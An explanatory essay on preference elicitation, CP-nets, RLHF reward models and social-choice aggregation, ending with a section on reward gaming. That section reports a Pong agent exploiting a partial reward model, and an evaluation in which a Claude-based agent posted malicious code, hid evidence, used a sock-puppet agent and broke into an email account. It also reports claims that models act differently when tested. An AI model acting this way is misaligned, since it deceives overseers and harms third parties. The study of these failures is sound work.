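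The housing study depends on something like a fixed preference. It measures accuracy against each person's choice after seeing every listing, which is a sensible standard only if that choice reveals what the person really wanted. If people construct their preferences entirely as they go, they are still doing so while reading the 100 listings, and "accuracy" means agreement with the last preference they constructed. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that people know their preferences poorly at the start than the claim that they have none.

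The reply is weaker when the method of asking changes the answer. Viappiani and colleagues point out that if a program first asked the student whether she wanted a room, a studio or an apartment, she might say "apartment" because she wants an unfurnished place and apartments are usually unfurnished. The program would then steer her away from the studio. Treating her answer as random error would not help, because everyone with the same hidden wish might make the same mistake. A program also cannot calculate the value of asking about an attribute its designers left out.

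A system can reasonably assume that a user has a fixed utility function during a short search among familiar options, provided the user can revise earlier answers. For unfamiliar products, it is safer to show options before asking for numbers. A system can also combine the two approaches, using example critiquing to find out which attributes matter and then a few bound queries to settle the remaining trade-offs.

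### Diners who change, and diners who hide

After the 2008 editorial, Goldsmith returned to these problems in *Who is Watching You Eat?* (Goldsmith, Mattei and Sloan, 2014). The paper alternates a survey of restaurant software with a short story about a contract killer. The 2015 version in the magazine AI Matters is subtitled "a noir preferences thriller".

In the survey part, Goldsmith and Junker ask what a restaurant would need to know to serve a regular customer as well as an expert waiter does. Recommender systems usually draw on many people's ratings, while a good waiter knows what a particular guest will want that night. Goldsmith and Junker consider CP-nets readable and expressive but note that they "cannot handle preferences that are not fixed". One remedy is a probabilistic CP-net, which gives each possible ranking a probability. In their example, a man who is drinking beer ranks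 burgers first with a probability of 60%, and steak or fish first otherwise.

Probabilities of this kind describe how often someone wants each dish, but not how that depends on what they ate before. If each visit is an independent draw, the man will want a burger on both of two consecutive visits 36% of the time, while someone who refuses to eat the same dish twice in a row will never want that. Goldsmith and Junker mention diners who want pizza at most once a week, or who tire of salmon and move on to beef. A designer could keep the utility function fixed by making recent meals part of each outcome, but with three dishes and a memory of five lunches there are 3⁵ = 243 possible histories. Even this would not predict when someone's taste will change permanently. Goldsmith and Junker write that their research community had been slow to develop representations that take time into account.

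Other diners might prefer that the restaurant knew less about their preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a man eats in the dining room with his wife and at the bar with his mistress. A CP-net can represent this with an arrow from companion to location, but anyone who reads the net learns about the affair.

The killer in the story works as a restaurant security consultant and leaves himself a way into every database he inspects. He combines the records of many restaurants and so learns more about the diners than any single restaurant knows. One victim always orders elderflower wine, which has a subtle flavour, so the killer picks a tasteless poison that builds up slowly. For another, he poisons the olive oil after checking that the target prefers it to butter. His most difficult target, Frank, books under names taken from the phone book and orders something different each time. Frank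 finally reserves a table in his own name, as a trap, at a place where he has been eating every Thursday.

The story is fiction, and the real software could do far less. The authors relied on marketing material and informal interviews, and found that most of the products they examined handled reservations and did not record what people ordered. But the mechanism is plausible. Even a record of a harmless-looking preference, such as one for olive oil, can help anyone who wants to predict what a person will do, and a more accurate record is more useful to both friends and enemies.

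The flight calculation left out this risk. It treated the $44 question as worth asking if it took less than $44 of the traveller's time and patience, but a stored answer can also leak or be used for someone else's purposes years later. This is a reason to stop asking earlier, to delete answers once the booking is complete, and to prefer bound queries, which reveal only as much as the decision requires.

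The 2008 editorial presented preferences mainly as something systems lacked and needed. The later paper still treats restaurants as a promising application, but it also raises the question of whether a waiter who recommends a dish is serving the guest or the restaurant. It cites evidence that showing people a suggested score changes the rating they give, which is another way a system can influence the preferences it is supposed to record.

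### Language models that ask the questions

Most of the systems above are limited to questions about attributes that a designer has listed in advance, but language models can generate questions about anything in ordinary words. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used a model to interview people about topics such as which articles they would like to read, and then to predict their judgments on new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions the participants wrote. Participants also said that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of, much as suggested apartments did in the housing study.

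Asking good questions is of little use if the model does not learn from the answers. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models learn a simulated traveller's preferences from the traveller's choices. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the traveller preferred. Most of the models improved little after the first round, while a simple program that updated probabilities over possible preferences kept improving. When the researchers trained language models to imitate that program's predictions, the models got better at recommending flights, and also hotels and products in a web shop. However, the simulated travellers had fixed preferences, so the experiment could not test how the models would handle a person who changes her mind on seeing the options.

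## From preference handling to AI alignment

The 2008 editorial discusses learning preferences from data only briefly. Goldsmith and Junker classify much of that work as data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of records, and cite the Netflix Prize, a contest in which Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. Learning soon became a larger part of the field, and Domshlak and colleagues (2011) survey it alongside representation and reasoning in *Preferences in AI*.

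Learning preferences became central to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend or according to human values. In the Netflix contest, a learned preference was a prediction of what a customer would enjoy. Alignment researchers use learned preferences to train the system itself, so a mistake in them can affect everything the system does.

### Learning a score from comparisons

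Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. This works well when someone can write the reward down, as with points in a video game, but it is unclear what formula would reward a robot for scrambling an egg properly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people supply the reward indirectly. Their method has three steps, which run continuously:

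1. The program acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards higher predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, adjusts its scores to fit all the comparisons so far.

The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. On eight robotics tasks with a known reward, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the reward. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 human comparisons, the program failed to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

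Developers later applied this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers train the language model further to produce answers that score highly. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues called RLHF the leading AI companies' primary strategy for making their models more capable and controllable.

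The reward model gets its scores from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(*a* ≻ *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(*a*) − r(*b*))))

Here r(*a*) and r(*b*) are the scores of two answers, and P(*a* ≻ *b*) is the predicted probability that a rater prefers *a*. Rearranging gives r(*a*) − r(*b*) = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 60% of raters prefer *a*, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. If 60% also prefer *b* to a third answer *c*, the gap between *a* and *c* is about 0.81, and the formula predicts that 69% will prefer *a* to *c*, even if nobody has compared them.

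A system that only maximises the score will give answer *a* every time, so the 40% of users who prefer the other answer never get it. Developers usually soften this with a penalty for departing from the original model. If that model gave both answers equally often, a penalty with weight 1 would lead to *a* 60% of the time, and a penalty with weight 0.1 would lead to *a* 98% of the time. But mixing the answers at random does not help users overall. A 60–40 mix gives a user a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% chance of getting the answer she prefers, compared with 60% if the system always gives *a*. To do better than 60%, the system has to find out which answer this particular user wants.

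### The five questions applied to a reward model

RLHF gives an answer to each of the editorial's five questions, though its inventors did not set out to do so.

| Question | Tools from preference handling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Partial orderings or utility functions | A utility function, so every two answers are comparable |
| Representation | CP-nets or additive scores over named attributes | A neural network that scores the whole answer |
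| Obtaining | Gambles, bound queries, example critiquing | Comparisons, often by paid raters |
| Reasoning | Searching for a chain of improvements | Subtracting one score from another |
| Computing | Searching for the best available outcome | Training the system to produce high-scoring answers |

Reward models have the advantage of speed. They compare any two answers almost instantly, whereas comparing two outcomes in a general CP-net is PSPACE-complete. But reward models cannot represent two answers as incomparable, and they are much harder to read. A user can look through a small CP-net and correct a rule that misrepresents her, but she cannot do that with millions of network weights.

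The raters are often not the people who will use the system. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters typically judge how well an answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not which answer they would want for themselves. The editorial's argument did not establish whose preferences a system should follow. In RLHF, the developer largely decides this by choosing the raters and writing their instructions.

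Christiano and colleagues also had to decide which questions to ask. They trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. They wrote that it would be ideal to choose questions by their expected value of information, as in the flight example, but they left this to future work.

This overlap is not evidence that the editorial influenced Christiano and colleagues, who cite neither it nor any article from its issue. They built mainly on earlier research on reinforcement learning from ratings and rankings, including two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues whose basic approach they followed.

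### What a single score leaves out

When a person marked two clips as incomparable, Christiano and colleagues left the pair out of the data. That is harmless if the clips are just confusing, but some options really are hard to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. A reward model must still give both options a score. If raters split evenly, the scores are equal, just as they would be for two options that everyone considers equally good. A trivial advantage, such as slightly better wording, then puts one ahead.

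Disagreement between people disappears in a similar way. A gap of 0.41 could mean that every rater is unsure and picks *a* six times out of ten, or that 60% slightly prefer *a* while 40% find it offensive. The comparisons look the same in both cases unless the developer records who made them.

Combining many people's judgments into one score is preference aggregation, even if nobody calls it that. Conitzer and colleagues show how much the choice of rule matters with 23 voters who rank three options:

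| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners:

- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
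- Ranked pairs looks at head-to-head votes. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. To break this cycle, the rule drops the narrowest result, which leaves B on top.

Standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count. If raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the options by total wins, which is also the Borda order. In this example, C would get the highest score, although most voters prefer B to C and C has the fewest first-place votes.

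The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies, which Conitzer and colleagues expect to be common among a chatbot's answers. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer *a* to *b*, and a developer adds a slightly clumsier version of *b* that everyone ranks just below *b*. Answer *a* now wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons, but *b* wins 40 + 100 = 140 and gets the highest score, even though no rater has changed her mind about *a* and *b*.

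Raters can exploit some rules for combining ratings. If two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third honestly rates it 3, the average is 5. The third rater can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the aggregation explicit. A jury could rank the answers to each prompt, and a voting rule chosen in advance could combine the rankings before developers train the reward model on them. Or a model could learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and developers could combine the predictions for a representative population. A system could also present several answers that together reflect the range of opinion, or different groups could have different systems. Although these remedies make the choice of rule visible, they cannot make it neutral. Kenneth Arrow proved in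 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) covers work that identifies conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of aggregation. It describes alignment as partly a search for fair principles for including people's different values.

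### CP-nets as ethical boundaries

Other researchers applied the older tools directly to alignment. In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) use one CP-net for a person's preferences and another for ethical priorities. A program measures the distance between the two orderings. If they are close enough, it follows the person's preferences. Otherwise, it goes down the person's list until it reaches an acceptable compromise.

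An invented dinner, with a doctor's advice in place of ethical priorities, illustrates the procedure. The diner prefers steak to fish, and wants wine with steak and water with fish. Her CP-net ranks the meals as follows:

1. steak with wine
2. steak with water
3. fish with water
4. fish with wine

The doctor recommends fish over steak and water over wine, all else being equal. The two nets rank four of the six pairs of meals in opposite ways. If the program allows only two such reversals, it cannot serve the diner's favourite, steak with wine. That meal differs from the doctor's first choice, fish with water, in both food and drink, while steak with water differs only in food. If one difference is acceptable, the program serves steak with water.

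In the researchers' experiments, following the ethical priorities did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions by the person's own standards. However, a simple count of reversals would give the same weight to serving wine instead of water as to serving a dish that the diner is allergic to, so a real system would also need hard constraints. Setting the thresholds is itself an ethical decision, and someone has to write the second CP-net. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) leaves open who should decide on the principles.

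They also describe a method that learns the boundaries from examples. A parent marks films as suitable or unsuitable for a child, and a recommender learns one policy from those examples and another from the child's ratings. The designer sets how much weight each policy gets. Nobody has to write rules by hand, but the parent's examples must cover enough cases for the system to generalise correctly.

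Francesca Rossi and Kristen Brent Venable, two of the four researchers behind the CP-net method, had co-written the 2008 special issue's article on constraint problems. In 2016, Rossi presented a paper called "Moral preferences" at the workshop series that Goldsmith and Junker had helped to organise. In slides on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, Rossi asks whether existing preference frameworks are ready to model ethical theories, since the frameworks and the theories both order actions and can leave some of them incomparable.

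Rossi and Mattei cite the editorial, along with the issue's article on group choices. They date the editorial to 2009, probably because AI Magazine put the Winter 2008 issue online on 2 February 2009. They include it among several references to show how active research on preferences had been, not to credit it with a particular idea. The use of CP-nets is better evidence of influence, but that influence comes from preference handling as a whole.

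There is also an indirect link to work on social choice. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that ethical principles could act as "voters" that rank a system's answers. They cite *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, by Greene, Rossi, Venable and colleagues.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question an assumption that most of this work shares. They call it the preferentist approach and divide it into four claims:

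1. People's choices approximately maximise a utility function.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should do so too.
3. A system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as well as possible.
4. A system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as well as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the claim about people's choices because human errors are systematic. A model that treats errors as random noise will count a bias as a preference. Defenders of the claim can add known biases to the model, but they may miss some, and they cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a person is pursuing her preferences badly or has different ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. They also recommend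 CP-nets, among other tools, for representing incomparable options, and cite a 2013 paper that Goldsmith co-wrote.

The claim about rational agents rests partly on the argument that others can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. The student's friend, who cannot choose between a hardcover and a paperback, might swap his hardcover for the paperback, then the paperback for a scuffed hardcover, and end up with something worse than he started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that he can protect himself by never accepting an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. He would then refuse the scuffed copy. This is a good reply, although it requires him to remember his earlier choices.

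Aligning a system with even one person is difficult because the person's preferences change, and the system can change them. Suppose an assistant earns 9 points for an easy request and 6 for a hard one. If it maximises its total over many requests, it has an incentive to steer the user towards easy ones. One could reply that the system should satisfy the preferences the user would have if she were better informed. That works when she is mistaken about the facts, but not when she adopts a new way of life and neither her old nor her new preferences are better informed.

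The case for combining everyone's preferences draws on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person and the system obey the axioms of expected utility, and the system prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(*x*) = w₁U₁(*x*) + … + wₙUₙ(*x*)

The theorem does not specify the weights, and does not apply to people with incomplete preferences. Even when preferences can be summed, they may be the wrong thing to sum. Most users might enjoy a model that produces copyrighted stories, but that does not mean the model should produce them.

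Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards for its role that the people affected have negotiated. A good assistant, for example, would help its user without harming others and would not pretend to know the answer to a hard personal choice. One objection is that people may disagree about the standards too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on rules is easier than agreeing on a ranking of all possible outcomes, and that groups can often use separate systems when their choices affect nobody else.

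That reply is plausible for many everyday uses, but it still requires aggregation. If people disagree about what a good assistant may refuse to do, someone has to combine their views, and the problems with voting rules return. The approach also differs less from current methods in practice than the critique first suggests. The authors accept reward models for narrow tasks and say that RLHF already works largely by teaching systems standards such as harmlessness. In their view, preferences remain useful evidence of what people value, but satisfying them is not the final aim.

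*Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops the objection about changing preferences by arguing that people have preferences at several levels and form them partly through interaction with AI systems. Judging a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express cannot distinguish a system that respects their choices from one that has shaped what they want. In the housing study, the suggested apartments may have slightly shaped what people wanted. An assistant that talks to someone every day would have many more opportunities to influence her.

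### Models that game the score

A reward model can also go wrong even if nobody's preferences change. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a program that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally could go on endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the program maximised that part. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped, because people could rate the strange behaviour lower once it appeared.

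This remedy requires people to recognise bad behaviour. Christiano returned to the problem in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The concern is that training rewards systems for high scores and not for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

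His example came from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a task. When people got in its way, it hid evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and broke into a maintainer's email. The incident is clear evidence that an agent can deceive people in pursuit of a task, but weaker evidence about the cause, since either a flawed reward model or a lack of adequate limits on the task could lead to this behavior.

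Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This undermines preference elicitation, because most methods assume that the options stay the same while a person judges them. That assumption holds for a product such as a camera, but a rater who approves of a model's answers during a test may be approving of behaviour that the model shows only during tests.

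In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expected that fixing known ways of gaming the score and building better graders would work for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling systems far more capable than people.
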